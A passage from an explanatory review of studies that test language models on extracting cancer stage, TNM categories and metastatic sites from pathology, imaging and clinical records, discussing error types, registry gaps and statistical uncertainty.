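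Two correctly copied values can also conflict. In the invented report at the start, the February biopsy showed grade 2 and the March operation showed grade 3. A model that reads the two original reports separately will extract both grades correctly, but a separate step is needed to choose which one goes into the registry, and tests on single reports don't cover that step.

In these tests, researchers have also already found the right document. Mallick and Roy removed 81 reports that were too sparse or about the wrong part of the body, but a hospital system will receive such reports and has to recognise them. Models also make errors when selecting documents. When Fisher and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the notes that discussed a patient's lymphoedema, 16 of 100 notes it selected did not discuss it.

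It is also uncertain how well any of these scores would carry over to another hospital. Mallick and Roy used reports from one centre, covering one type of cancer in one reporting style. Only one of the nine studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed tested a model on reports from an institution that had not been involved in developing it.

An accuracy score counts every field equally, so a model loses one point for calling a tumour of the cheek a tumour of the gum, the same as for missing an involved margin. To know which errors would have changed a patient's treatment, researchers would have to track how people use the extracted values, and none of these studies did.

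## Tests of inference: working out a stage from described findings

When a report gives no T category, a model has to work it out from the findings. To classify the 7 mm tumour in the invented report as T1b, the model has to find the measurement, connect it with the correct breast, and apply the rule that an invasive breast tumour of more than 5 mm but not more than 10 mm is T1b. A mistake in any of these steps can give the wrong category. To work out the stage group, the model also needs the N and M categories and the table that combines all three.

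*Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* describes a test of several models on 594 reports covering 21 cancers. All the models were notably worse at working out the stage group than at naming the type of cancer.

Inferring a stage can be almost as accurate as copying it, though. *Cancer staging data collection using rules-based natural language processing*, a 2026 study in Western Australia, used hand-written rules instead of a language model. Some of the breast and bowel cancer reports stated the T category. Melanoma reports rarely did, so the program worked out most of those categories from the tumour's size and ulceration. Its F1 score for T was 0.90 on melanoma, compared with 0.92 on breast cancer and 0.95 on bowel cancer. The difference was small, probably because ordinary code applied the rule every time.

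### Two diameters added together

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification*, had two models, Mixtral 8x7B and Med42 70B, infer T and N from 800 breast cancer reports in The Cancer Genome Atlas. Both models are several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. But the models wrote out their reasoning, so readers can see where some of the errors arose. In one version of the test, the model read 40 reports without being told the answers, wrote its own list of staging rules and applied them to new reports.

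One of the new reports described two invasive tumours in the right breast, measuring 3.6 cm and 2.5 cm. Mixtral reasoned as follows:

3.6 cm + 2.5 cm = 6.1 cm, which is more than 5 cm, so the category is T3.

The model extracted both measurements and added them correctly, but breast cancer staging does not add tumour sizes together. The American College of Surgeons' *AJCC 8th Edition Staging* (2023), a slide presentation on the American Joint Committee on Cancer's manual, states that when one breast contains several tumours, the largest determines the T category and the suffix (m) records that there is more than one. A tumour of up to 2 cm is T1, one of more than 2 cm and up to 5 cm is T2, and a larger one is T3. The largest tumour here measured 3.6 cm, so the correct category is T2, or T2(m) in full.

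A model that consistently added tumour diameters together, instead of using the largest, would overstage many patients. *Clinicopathological characteristics and factors associated with axillary lymph node metastasis*, a 2026 breast cancer study, includes 66 patients with more than one invasive tumour in the breast. Based on the largest tumour, 36 of them were T1. The summed diameter was 2 cm or less in only 14 of those 36, so adding the diameters would move the other 22 into a higher T category.

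Whether confusing T2 with T3 changes the stage group depends on the lymph nodes. In the Merck Manuals' *Anatomic Staging of Breast Cancer*, a T2 tumour with N1 nodes and no distant spread is stage IIB, and a T3 tumour with the same nodes is stage IIIA. With N2 nodes, both are stage IIIA. A test that scored only the stage group would therefore miss some of these errors.

Lee and colleagues describe two other mistakes with tumour size. In one, the model correctly wrote that T3 covers tumours of more than 5 cm, but then required a 5.5 cm tumour to grow into the chest wall or skin as well, and answered T2. In the other, it used the 5 cm limit but treated 5.2 cm as below it.

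The model made a different kind of error on a report of an 8 cm breast tumour that had ulcerated the skin. The pathologist had correctly written "pT4b", since ulceration of the skin makes a breast tumour T4b whatever its size. The model used only the size and answered T3, inferring the category when it could have copied it from the report. Lee and colleagues found other errors like this. A safer design would first search the report for a stated category and infer one only if the search found nothing.

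Lee and colleagues also sorted 208 of Mixtral's errors on T by cause. They chose errors that the model made with one method and avoided with another, so the share of errors due to each cause may not hold for all of its errors.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong comparison of numbers or wrong arithmetic | 115 |
| Fact missed or misread | 43 |
| Wrong staging rule | 28 |
| Other faulty reasoning | 16 |
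| Problem in the reference answer or the report | 6 |

Giving models the staging rules did not reliably reduce errors. When Lee and colleagues added passages from the staging manual to each prompt, Med42's error rate on T fell from 23.1% to 16.4%, but Mixtral's rose from 13.8% to 18.5%. They suggest using ordinary code for the numbers, as Mallick and Roy did with size bands. Code would put 5.2 cm in the right band and could pick the larger of two tumours. But it would still have returned T3 for the 8 cm tumour unless the model had also extracted the finding of ulceration.

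### The right rule from the right edition

Staging rules differ between cancers and change over time. Lee and colleagues' reference answers followed the seventh edition of the manual. The eighth edition has the same size limits for breast cancer, and the College of American Pathologists (2026) still specifies that edition in its June protocol for reporting breast operations. A ninth version is already in use for cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. Pan, Kakavand and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Examination of the Changes Proposed by the AJCCCCEP*, assess a proposed ninth edition for bowel cancer that would count tumour deposits as a separate factor. If that edition is adopted, a model that applies only the eighth could extract every finding correctly and still assign the wrong stage.

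Even knowing the edition may not be enough to tell which rule applies, because the eighth edition's criteria for mouth cancer changed in 2020. That change matters in one of the most informative tests of current models.

### Five models and two specialists on the same reports

Ai, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial large language models for oral cavity cancer staging*, gave five models 104 MRI reports on patients with mouth cancer. The radiologists who wrote the reports had described the tumours and lymph nodes without giving T and N categories. An oral surgeon with 18 years of experience and an oncologist with 13 staged the cancers from the same reports. Two head and neck radiologists agreed on the reference answers.

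| Reader | T correct | N correct | Stage group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 80.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.0 | 71.2% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 70.2% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.3% | 88.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.8% | 63.5% | 53.8% |
| Oral surgeon | 76.9% | 76.9% | 68.3% |
| Oncologist | 74.0% | 77.9% | 71.2% |

DeepSeek was clearly the weakest model. The other four models scored higher than the two specialists on N and on the stage group, but none of the differences between these models and the specialists was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

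The most serious errors concerned T4b tumours, the most extensive kind, which surgeons often cannot remove. Of the 18 in the reference standard, DeepSeek staged 13 too low, compared with 7 for ChatGPT 5.4, 6 for each of the two older ChatGPT versions and 4 for Gemini. The opposite error was rarer: each model staged between one and four of the 42 T4a tumours as T4b.

Gemini also had trouble with T4a, using that category for only 18 tumours when the reference standard had 42. It put 46 tumours in T3, where the reference standard had 22. Even if all 18 of its T4a answers were right, it missed 24 T4a tumours. It put only 4 of those in T4b, so it staged at least 20 too low. The 2020 change to the criteria may explain many of these errors. A mouth tumour more than 4 cm across and more than 10 mm deep was T3 under the original eighth edition but is T4a under the revised criteria. Ai and colleagues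 observed that the models applied the update inconsistently and think this may have lowered the models' accuracy on T. Whenever a model named its edition, it named the eighth, so a doctor who checked only the edition would not have found the error.

DeepSeek also put one patient in category N3c, which does not exist. A schema with a fixed list of categories would have blocked that answer.

The specialists had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes. In mouth cancer, N3b generally means that cancer has visibly broken out of a lymph node. The reference standard contained eight N3b cases. The surgeon chose N3b 13 times, so at least five of those answers were wrong, while the oncologist chose it twice and missed at least six cases. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to both specialists, because Ai and colleagues did not tell them whether they could consult the manual, and in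 practice they would normally discuss the images with a radiologist. Their 30% error rate is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to stage cancer from descriptive reports than of how often they stage their own patients wrongly.

*Confirmation of Large Language Models in Head and Neck Cancer Staging* (Kayaalp, Bölek and Yaşar, 2025) tested language models on summaries of the records of 202 patients at Ankara University. Researchers summarised the findings relevant to staging by hand and gave each summary to a model with the question "What is the TNM stage?" ChatGPT-4o matched the clinicians' stage for 85.6% of patients, Grok 3 for 75.2% and DeepSeek V3 for 67.3%. Because people had already picked out the findings, many of the errors probably came from misapplying the staging rules, though some summaries may also have lacked a necessary detail.

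Choosing the right staging rule is difficult for head and neck cancers. The larynx has separate criteria for its upper, middle and lower parts. Cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, has two staging systems, and which one applies depends on whether the tumour tests positive for a protein called p16. The models' perfect score on M does not show that they can identify distant metastases, because none of the 202 patients had any.

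A larger study, *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-5 with the majority vote of five junior radiologists on 552 reports from two hospitals, covering six cancers. It reports overall accuracy of 82.1% for GPT-5 and 77.0% for the radiologists. The radiologists' answer for a patient counted as correct only if T, N and M were all right, but the paper gives them 425 fully correct answers and only 375 correct M categories, which is impossible. GPT-5's figures have the same problem, with 453 correct overall and 420 correct on M. The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 beats junior radiologists.

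### When the report does not mention a structure

Xu and colleagues excluded incomplete reports, and Ai and colleagues excluded 98 of the 202 reports they retrieved, mostly because the radiologist had not given the depth of invasion. Both tests therefore avoided much of the common difficulty of interpreting missing findings. If a radiologist does not mention the eye socket, for example, the tumour may not have reached it, or the radiologist may not have checked.

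Some teams tell the model to assume that a finding is absent if the report does not mention it. In *Beyond Reporting*, Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, MRI reports on 38 patients with cancer of the nasopharynx. Their prompt told it to assume that the tumour had not invaded any structure the report did not mention. A stricter rule would leave many patients without a T category. Claude gave the right category for 35 of the 38 patients and staged the tumour too high in the other three.

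Asari and colleagues also asked Claude to list structures that the report did not mention and that would raise the T category if the tumour had invaded them. Two radiologists then looked at the scans again and changed two patients from T3 to T4. One tumour had spread inside the skull and the other involved a cranial nerve. The reference standard for scoring the T categories came from the reports, so T3 had counted as correct for both patients, and a model could have scored 100% while giving both the wrong stage.

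The reports left out 208 structures that could have raised a patient's category, and Claude's list included only 81 of them (39%). The radiologists checked the structures on the list, so invasion of any of the other 127 could have gone unnoticed.

It also produced 127 false flags, or 3.3 per patient. In 57, invasion of the structure could not have raised the T category. In 55, the structure, such as the skin, was not part of the staging system. Nine gave the wrong T category for a structure, and six concerned structures that the radiologist had mentioned. About 43% of the false flags were for the 13 patients whose tumours were already T4, the highest category. Turning the check off for those patients would remove these flags without losing any useful ones.

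*Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment* (Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on 101 CT reports of pancreatic cancer. The researchers asked it for T, N, M and resectability (whether a surgeon could remove the tumour), and for any information missing from the report. Claude was right on T for 84.1% of patients, on N for 92.1%, on M for 98.0% and on resectability for 87.1%.

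| Field | Reports with missing information | Gaps that Claude flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 5 |
| N | 35 | 30 |
| M | 2 | 2 |
| Resectability | 6 | 3 |

Claude was good at flagging missing basic facts, such as the size of the tumour, but worse at flagging facts that were too vague. When a radiologist wrote that "multiple" lymph nodes were involved, Claude did not flag the missing number, which the Japanese staging rules require to divide N1 into N1a and N1b. It also did not flag when the radiologist left out how far the tumour extended around a blood vessel, which surgeons need to know.

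A model can also overstate the extent of disease when a report leaves out information. For three patients, the radiologist who set the reference answers could not classify resectability from the report, but Claude classified all three tumours as unresectable because of local spread. It made the opposite mistake for three T categories and two N categories, answering "unknown" when the report contained enough information.

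In the reference answers, Fujisawa and colleagues also treated a report as M0 if it did not mention distant metastases, so a high score on M does not show that the radiologist ruled them out.

### Staging too high and staging too low

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Structured Lymphoma Progression Reports from Cross-sectional Imaging* (Prucker, Bressem and colleagues, 2025) used two open models, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, to summarise the scan reports of 65 patients with lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The stage of a lymphoma depends mainly on where the disease is. Disease in several groups of lymph nodes on one side of the diaphragm is stage II, and disease in nodes on both sides is stage III. If a model overlooks the only affected nodes below the diaphragm, a stage III lymphoma will look like stage II.

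Llama 3.3 missed disease in 2.9% of its decisions about lymph nodes and 1.5% of those about other organs, and Llama 4 in 1.3% and 0.6%. Neither model invented a site of disease. Llama 3.3 staged patients too high in 4.6% of its outputs and too low in 1.0%. For Llama 4 the figures were 1.5% and 1.0%. Missing a site can make a stage too low but not too high, so the models must have overstaged patients by misapplying the staging rules or misjudging the findings.

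These rates are uncertain because they conflict with other figures from the same study. Together with confusions between neighbouring categories, such as II and IIE, they imply that 7.2% of Llama 3.3's stages and 4.6% of Llama 4's were wrong. But Prucker and colleagues also report staging accuracies of 60% and 85%, which imply error rates of 40% and 15%, and they do not explain the difference. The rates for missed sites have no such discrepancy.

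| Study and model | Staged too high | Staged too low |
|---|---|---|
| Prucker and colleagues, Llama 3.3, lymphoma stage | 9 of 195 outputs | 2 of 195 outputs |
| Prucker and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout, lymphoma stage | 3 of 195 outputs | 2 of 195 outputs |
| Asari and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, T category | 3 of 38 patients | 0 of 38 patients |
| Fujisawa and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, T category | 3 of 101 patients | 9 of 101 patients |
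| Ai and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.4, tumours at the T4a/T4b boundary | 2 of 42 T4a tumours | 7 of 18 T4b tumours |

The direction of error seems to depend more on the cancer and the wording than on the model. Claude overstaged nasopharyngeal cancers and mostly understaged pancreatic ones, where it did not always treat "contact" with a blood vessel as a possible sign of invasion. On the same pancreatic reports, it put 8 of 47 resectable tumours in a less operable group, but it never called a tumour resectable when the radiologist had put it in a less operable group.

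*Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports* describes frequent overstaging of early oesophageal cancer. Models often relied mainly on descriptions of localised wall thickening and staged T1 tumours as T2 or T3. A hospital therefore can't correct for the errors by assuming that models generally stage too high or too low.

### How much small samples can support

Most of these studies used reports from a single hospital, and the groups that matter most were small. Ai and colleagues had only 18 T4b tumours. ChatGPT 5.4 understaged 7 of them (39%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. Asari and colleagues reported 92% accuracy on 38 patients, but the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 97%. In the pancreatic study, Claude flagged all five gaps in T, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about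 50%.

Many reports can also come from very few patients. *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an entry to a lung cancer competition in which nine radiologists had each described the same cases. The team's best system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It got T, N and M all right in 91% of the 54 reports used to tune it, which covered six cases, but in only 65% of the 81 test reports, which covered nine. Each test case had nine reports, so one difficult case could lower the test score by as much as 11 percentage points. The paper's margin of error, about 10 points, treats the 81 reports as independent, so it understates the uncertainty.

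The system was least accurate on rare categories. The test set had ten reports in category M1a, which includes spread to the other lung, but the training examples had none. The system recognised four of the ten and classified most of the others as M0. Its overall accuracy on M was still 89%, because most of the test reports were M0 or M1c.

Some disagreements would remain in a larger sample. One report in Yeh and colleagues' training data described a 47 mm lung tumour with "possible invasion" of the left pulmonary artery. The radiologists who labelled the data went by size and chose T2b, but two experienced lung specialists on the research team chose T4.

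## Tests on whole patient records: metastases and stage across many notes

*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,939 cancer patients at UNC Health, a hospital group in North Carolina. The median patient had 202 reports. Any of a patient's reports may answer a question about stage or metastasis, and several may give different answers. Suppose that the woman in the invented report at the start also has these documents in her record.

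| Date | Document | What the doctor wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | CT report | 9 mm liver lesion, possibly a metastasis |
| 20 March 2026 | Clinic note | Liver metastasis on CT, awaiting MRI |
| 2 April 2026 | MRI report | Liver lesion is a haemangioma (a harmless knot of blood vessels) |
| 5 May 2026 | Clinic note, with the history pasted from 20 March | Liver metastasis on CT, awaiting MRI |
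| 8 February 2028 | Bone scan report | New metastases in the spine |

She never had a liver metastasis. Her left breast cancer was stage IIB at diagnosis and is still stage IIB, although she has had metastases in her spine since February 2028.

Simple rules for combining these documents give the wrong answer. Accepting any single mention would record a liver metastasis. So would going with the majority, because two notes list the metastasis and only the MRI report rules it out. Using the most recent mention of the liver also fails, because the May note is newer than the MRI report but repeats older text.

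Sagiraju and Abhyankar (2026) extracted cancer stage from more than two million notes at the health data company Truveta. In *Behind the scenes*, they list pasted text, refuted diagnoses and timing among the difficulties they had.

Counting any mention becomes riskier as the record grows. Fuchs and colleagues cut each patient's record down to the most relevant reports, which left a median of 39. If a model wrongly reported a metastasis in 1% of notes, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false metastasis in 39 notes would be

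1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.32.

Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true figure would be lower, but a model that scores very well on single notes can still mislabel many patients.

### Errors of time and conflicting notes

An early test used CORAL, a set of 40 breast and pancreatic cancer notes that specialists at the University of California, San Francisco, had annotated in detail. Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) had an oncologist check GPT-4's answers on half of the notes. The oncologist found 68% of the answers correct, and the most common error was returning information from the note that did not answer the question.

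Fuchs and colleagues tested newer models on a task closer to a registrar's job. Each model read a patient's reports from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after and filled in eight registry fields. The hospital registry supplied the reference answers. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120b, both from 2025, had F1 scores of around 0.8 for grade, laterality and a summary stage.

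Dates were the hardest facts to extract. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time, though about 85% of their dates fell within 30 days of the registry's. When the exact date was unclear, the stronger models typically gave only the month or year, which was reasonable but counted as wrong. The two smallest models were more likely to guess.

An error of 30 days is harmless for many research questions, but it matters for whether a metastasis was present at diagnosis, because a small shift can reclassify "later spread" as "stage IV at diagnosis".

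The task was also easier than ordinary registry work. Fuchs and colleagues included only patients who had no earlier cancer in the registry and who were diagnosed and first treated within UNC Health. They scored only patients whose text fit within every model's length limit, which removed the longest records.

Studies outside cancer show similar trouble with the timing of events. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, a 2026 study of American heart registries, human abstractors sorted the registries' questions into six levels of ambiguity, and questions about timing were at the most ambiguous level. The model's accuracy fell steadily as ambiguity rose and was far below that of the human abstractors.

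*CliniCIRCA* (2026) describes a system that builds timelines from mental health records. Human reviewers found 608 timing errors in 52 notes, and only two notes had none. In 151 cases, the patient had been taking a medicine before admission, but the system linked it to the admission itself. A cancer system that made the same mistake would date an old metastasis to the day of the latest note.

Models can make such errors by overlooking short words. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026), a model marked which sentences in radiology reports referred to change over time. Of its 30 clear mistakes on that task, 28 came from overlooking words such as "old".

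People who abstract records by hand also decide which notes to trust, and they find it hard to put that judgement into a prompt. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) spent eight months building an extraction tool with seven cancer research teams in California. The teams attempted 14 tasks and could complete only two without substantial rework. Much of the difficulty came from uncertain wording, timing, and the need to weigh one source against another. The software that removed patients' identities had also deleted important dates from some of the hospital's notes.

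### Metastases in the records of 579 lung cancer patients

The most detailed test of metastasis extraction comes from Emory University in Atlanta. In *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (October 2026), Balaji, Campbell and colleagues asked three models whether patients with the most common type of lung cancer had any metastasis, and whether they had one in the brain or elsewhere in the central nervous system.

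Their main data set contained 579 patients and 24,887 notes of 69 types, from scan reports to nursing notes. The reference answers came from the hospital's cancer registry, which mainly records how far a cancer has spread at diagnosis, so the team used only notes written within 30 days before or after the diagnosis date. Without this limit, a model that correctly found a metastasis from the following year would have been marked wrong. The limit also means that the test does not measure whether a model can separate the original extent of a cancer from its later spread, which is the hardest part of reading a long record.

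All three models ran on the hospital's own computers. Balaji and colleagues trained GatorTron, a small model that sorts text into categories, on 463 of the 579 patients. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, and Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, answered "yes" or "no" without extra training. Both are well behind the current leading models. To compare all three fairly, the team measured accuracy only on the 116 patients held back from GatorTron's training (115 for the brain), about a fifth of the total.

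| Site and model | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metastasis, GatorTron | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Any metastasis, Llama 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Any metastasis, MedGemma | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Brain, GatorTron | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brain, Llama 3.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Brain, MedGemma | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Liver, MedGemma | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Bone, MedGemma | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
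| Distant lymph nodes, MedGemma | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The differences between Llama and MedGemma are too small to rank them. The published figures imply that the registry counted 14 test patients with brain metastases and that each model found 10 of them. For distant lymph nodes, the figures are consistent with two true cases among the 11 patients flagged. MedGemma may have confused distant nodes with nearby ones, but Balaji and colleagues did not analyse those errors, and two true cases are too few to support firm conclusions.

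The second data set contained 644 scan reports from 2010 to 2021, from 22 patients in two earlier clinical trials. Two trained annotators labelled each report under an oncologist's supervision. Here the models read one report at a time. MedGemma's F1 score for any metastasis was 0.93, Llama's was 0.88 and GatorTron's was 0.76.

These scores are higher than those against the registry, partly because scan reports describe metastases more directly than a mixture of clinic notes, phone records and nursing notes. Many of the 644 reports also repeated the same phrases about the same patient, so a model that interpreted one correctly could get several right. The perfect patient-level scores of Llama and MedGemma are uninformative because all 22 patients had a metastasis at some point, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

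The results for brain metastases are more useful because 8 of the 22 patients had them and 14 did not. The patient counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | F1 score by report | Patients with brain metastases found (of 8) | Other patients wrongly flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.50 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 8 | 1 |
| MedGemma | 0.86 | 5 | 1 |

Llama and MedGemma had the same F1 score by report, but MedGemma missed three of the eight patients and Llama missed none. The two kinds of score can differ because a patient with ten positive scans counts ten times in the score by report and once in the score by patient. MedGemma's recall by report was 0.89, so the few positive reports it missed were probably concentrated in patients with few positive scans.

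### What the sentence filter removes

Balaji and colleagues shortened the notes before giving them to the models. A program searched each note for terms such as "metastasis", "widespread disease" and "stage IV". It kept only the sentences containing a listed term, or the whole note if there were none. This cut the average patient's text by 71%, from 24,193 to 7,082 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

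The filter can create an error by removing the sentence that resolves a suspicion. Suppose the invented patient's MRI report contains two sentences: "CT on 10 March raised the possibility of liver metastasis. The lesion is a haemangioma." If "haemangioma" is not on the list, the model receives only the first sentence, so a metastasis that the radiologist has ruled out still appears possible.

The filter can also cause omissions. "High grade" is on its list, so if a doctor wrote "High grade tumour in the left lung. Several new deposits in the liver", the filter would keep the first sentence and delete the second, unless "deposits" is also on the list. If the doctor had left out "high grade", the model would have received the whole note. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have removed relevant context, but they did not run the models on unfiltered notes to measure the effect.

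A filter's mistakes are hard to detect afterwards. In the registry test, all four brain metastases that Llama missed were classified as cases where the patient's available notes did not clearly mention a metastasis. Balaji and colleagues suggest that the evidence was in notes they did not have. That is plausible, but if the reviewers read the filtered text, they could not have told a sentence deleted by the filter from a missing note. This kind of hidden error is less likely on the 644 scan reports, because the annotators had the complete report beside the filtered text and had to read the whole report before recording a negative.

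### When "suspicious" counts as negative

For those 644 reports, the annotators gave a negative label when a radiologist called a lesion "suspicious" or "worrisome" for metastasis and nothing confirmed it. Under this rule, the CT report on the invented patient's liver would get the same label as a clean scan.

The rule gives the right answer for her, because the lesion turned out to be harmless. In another patient, the same words might describe a real metastasis that a biopsy confirms a month later. A model that correctly answered "yes" to the first report would then lose a point, while one that missed the metastasis by answering "no" would gain one. The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93 for any metastasis and 0.88 for brain metastasis, but this shows only that they applied the rule consistently.

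The annotators also had to record a metastasis when the context strongly implied one, for instance when a report mentioned treatment for it, but record none when the doctor only suspected one. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". A third answer, "suspected", would be much more useful for screening patients for a drug trial, since a patient with a suspicious brain lesion needs another scan before anyone can decide.

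Ambiguous wording also causes errors in other cancers. In *Phenotyping prostate cancer in a national health system using large language models*, Dykstra and Tsao (2026) report precision of 100% for lymph node metastases and 97.9% for bone metastases on PSMA PET/CT, which highlights prostate cancer cells. Precision was 88 to 90% on ordinary CT reports and 84 to 86% on pelvic MRI reports, largely because the radiologists' language was less definite. A system that treats all reports equally ignores this difference when two scans of the same patient conflict.

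### Registry gaps that look like model errors

Balaji and colleagues began with 1,260 patients and took the correct answers from a registry. They excluded 675 patients (54%) from the main test because at least one metastasis field in the registry was missing or unknown and no other field recorded a metastasis.

A test restricted to complete registry records may leave out many of the sickest patients, whose records are often the most complicated. Balaji and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.2 million Americans with the same type of lung cancer, in which 71% lacked at least one of the variables studied and the gaps were especially common among patients with poorer survival.

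Even complete fields were sometimes wrong. Balaji and colleagues read the notes for every disagreement between the registry and two of the models about whether the patient had any metastasis.

| Reason for the disagreement | GatorTron | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Notes clearly describe a metastasis that the registry lacks | 4 | 9 |
| Ambiguous wording | 10 | 6 |
| No clear evidence in the available notes | 3 | 6 |
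| Clear model error | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 23 |

Only 2 of MedGemma's 23 apparent errors were clear mistakes by the model. In nine, MedGemma's answer matched the notes and the registry was wrong or out of date. If those nine counted as correct, accuracy on the 116 patients would rise from 80% to 88%.

However, the reviewers checked only patients on whom the model and the registry disagreed, so a metastasis that both missed still counts as a correct negative after the correction. A fair estimate would also require reviewing a random sample of the patients on whom they agreed.

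Gaps in the registry can also inflate a weaker model's score. In four of GatorTron's disagreements with the registry, the notes clearly described a metastasis that the registry lacked, compared with nine of MedGemma's. GatorTron probably missed some of the metastases that MedGemma found and was marked correct because the registry had missed them too. It was also trained on registry labels, so it would have learned to repeat the mistakes in any wrong labels among its 463 training patients.

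Balaji and colleagues then ran MedGemma on the 675 patients they had excluded. It classified 302 of them (45%) as having a metastasis. Reviewers read the notes of ten randomly chosen patients with a positive classification and ten with a negative one, before seeing the model's answers. All ten negative answers and eight of the ten positive ones were correct. Both errors involved an unconfirmed suspicion.

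This is promising for finding gaps, but only ten positive answers were checked, so the true precision could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%. If it is 80%, the model would wrongly record metastases for about 60 of the 302 patients. Balaji and colleagues propose using the model to point registry staff to the relevant notes and letting them decide.

### TLM-Oncology and stage in five cancers

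Truveta's model, TLM-Oncology, extracts stage on a much larger scale. In *Large language models to extract cancer staging data from clinical documentation* (*JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics*, 2026), Abhyankar, Rao and colleagues applied it to 2,149,136 notes on patients with bladder, breast, cervical, colorectal or prostate cancer. The model produced 2,747,800 staging records for 217,768 patients.

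Each record links the stage and TNM values to a cancer, a type of stage, a staging method and a time. These links help with some of the problems in a long patient record, where "stage II" alone could belong to an earlier cancer. A researcher can use "stage II, breast cancer, at diagnosis" to separate the original stage from later events.

Clinical terminologists, who specialise in medical coding systems, labelled 700 notes as the reference standard. The team trained the model on bladder, cervical and colorectal cancer, then tested it on those three plus breast and prostate cancer. A record counted as correct only if every value and every link in it was right. By this measure, precision ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 for the three cancers in the training data and from 0.83 to 1.00 for breast and prostate cancer. The F1 scores of the two groups did not differ significantly, which suggests that the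 method can transfer to other cancers, though the team tested only two.

Most of the errors were omissions, which the precision figures don't reflect. The model did better on pathology reports, which have a more regular structure, than on clinic notes and scan reports.

Missing one mention of the stage can do less harm in a whole record than in a single report, because doctors repeat the stage in other notes. TLM-Oncology produced an average of nearly 13 records per patient. If a model missed 20% of mentions independently, and a patient's stage appeared in three notes, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But pasted text has the same wording each time, so a model that misses it once will probably miss it again. Repetition also doesn't help patients whose stage appears in only one note.

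Copying text between notes also repeats any errors in it. If a doctor mistypes a stage and colleagues paste it into five later notes, TLM-Oncology could extract the wrong stage six times, even though each extraction matches its note. Someone then has to choose one stage from the patient's many records. Sagiraju and Abhyankar report that Truveta has since extended the extraction to all solid tumours, in more than 750,000 patients.

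### Metastatic sites in a survival model

Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) at University Hospital Essen in Germany used extracted metastatic sites to predict how long patients would live. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, they ran Llama 4 Scout on notes and discharge reports for 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer, using only documents from before each patient's first treatment at the hospital. The model listed each patient's metastatic sites and other illnesses, and assessed matters such as pain and mobility.

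For patients with stage IV disease, the researchers compared the metastatic sites the model extracted with a structured hospital database that covered 968 of the lung cancer patients and 404 of the colon cancer patients. The published comparison shows how often each site occurs, which is weaker evidence than a patient-by-patient check. If the database and the model both list liver metastases in 40 of 100 patients, the frequencies match even if the model named 10 patients who don't have them and missed 10 who do.

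When a patient had both kinds of document, Kiermeyer and colleagues merged the results with a logical "or", so a metastasis in either one counted as present. This recovers sites that one document leaves out, but a discharge report that rules out a liver metastasis cannot cancel an earlier note that mentioned one. If neither document yielded a metastasis, the program set every site to "false", which has the same drawback as filling an empty M field with M0.

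A separate check on other illnesses again showed that gaps in a database can make correct extractions look like hallucinations. Most of the illnesses the model extracted were absent from the hospital's structured records. Kiermeyer and colleagues drew a random sample of these missing illnesses and read the notes. The model was right in 266 of 269 cases for lung cancer (98.9%) and 242 of 251 for colon cancer (96.4%). An automatic comparison with the structured records would have marked all 520 as invented. They did not publish a similar review for metastatic sites, where it is easier to mistake a suspected finding for a confirmed one than it is with a diagnosis such as high blood pressure.

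Adding the extracted facts to stage improved the survival predictions. The C-index, roughly the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of survival (0.5 is chance), rose from 0.64 with stage alone to 0.72 for lung cancer, and from 0.59 to 0.70 for colon cancer. These gains are weak evidence that the metastatic sites were right, because other extracted facts contributed to them. In colon cancer, impaired mobility and abnormal findings on examination influenced the predictions more than any metastatic site did. Predictions can also improve across thousands of patients even if some individual records list a metastasis in the wrong organ.

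## How a wrong fact reaches a treatment decision

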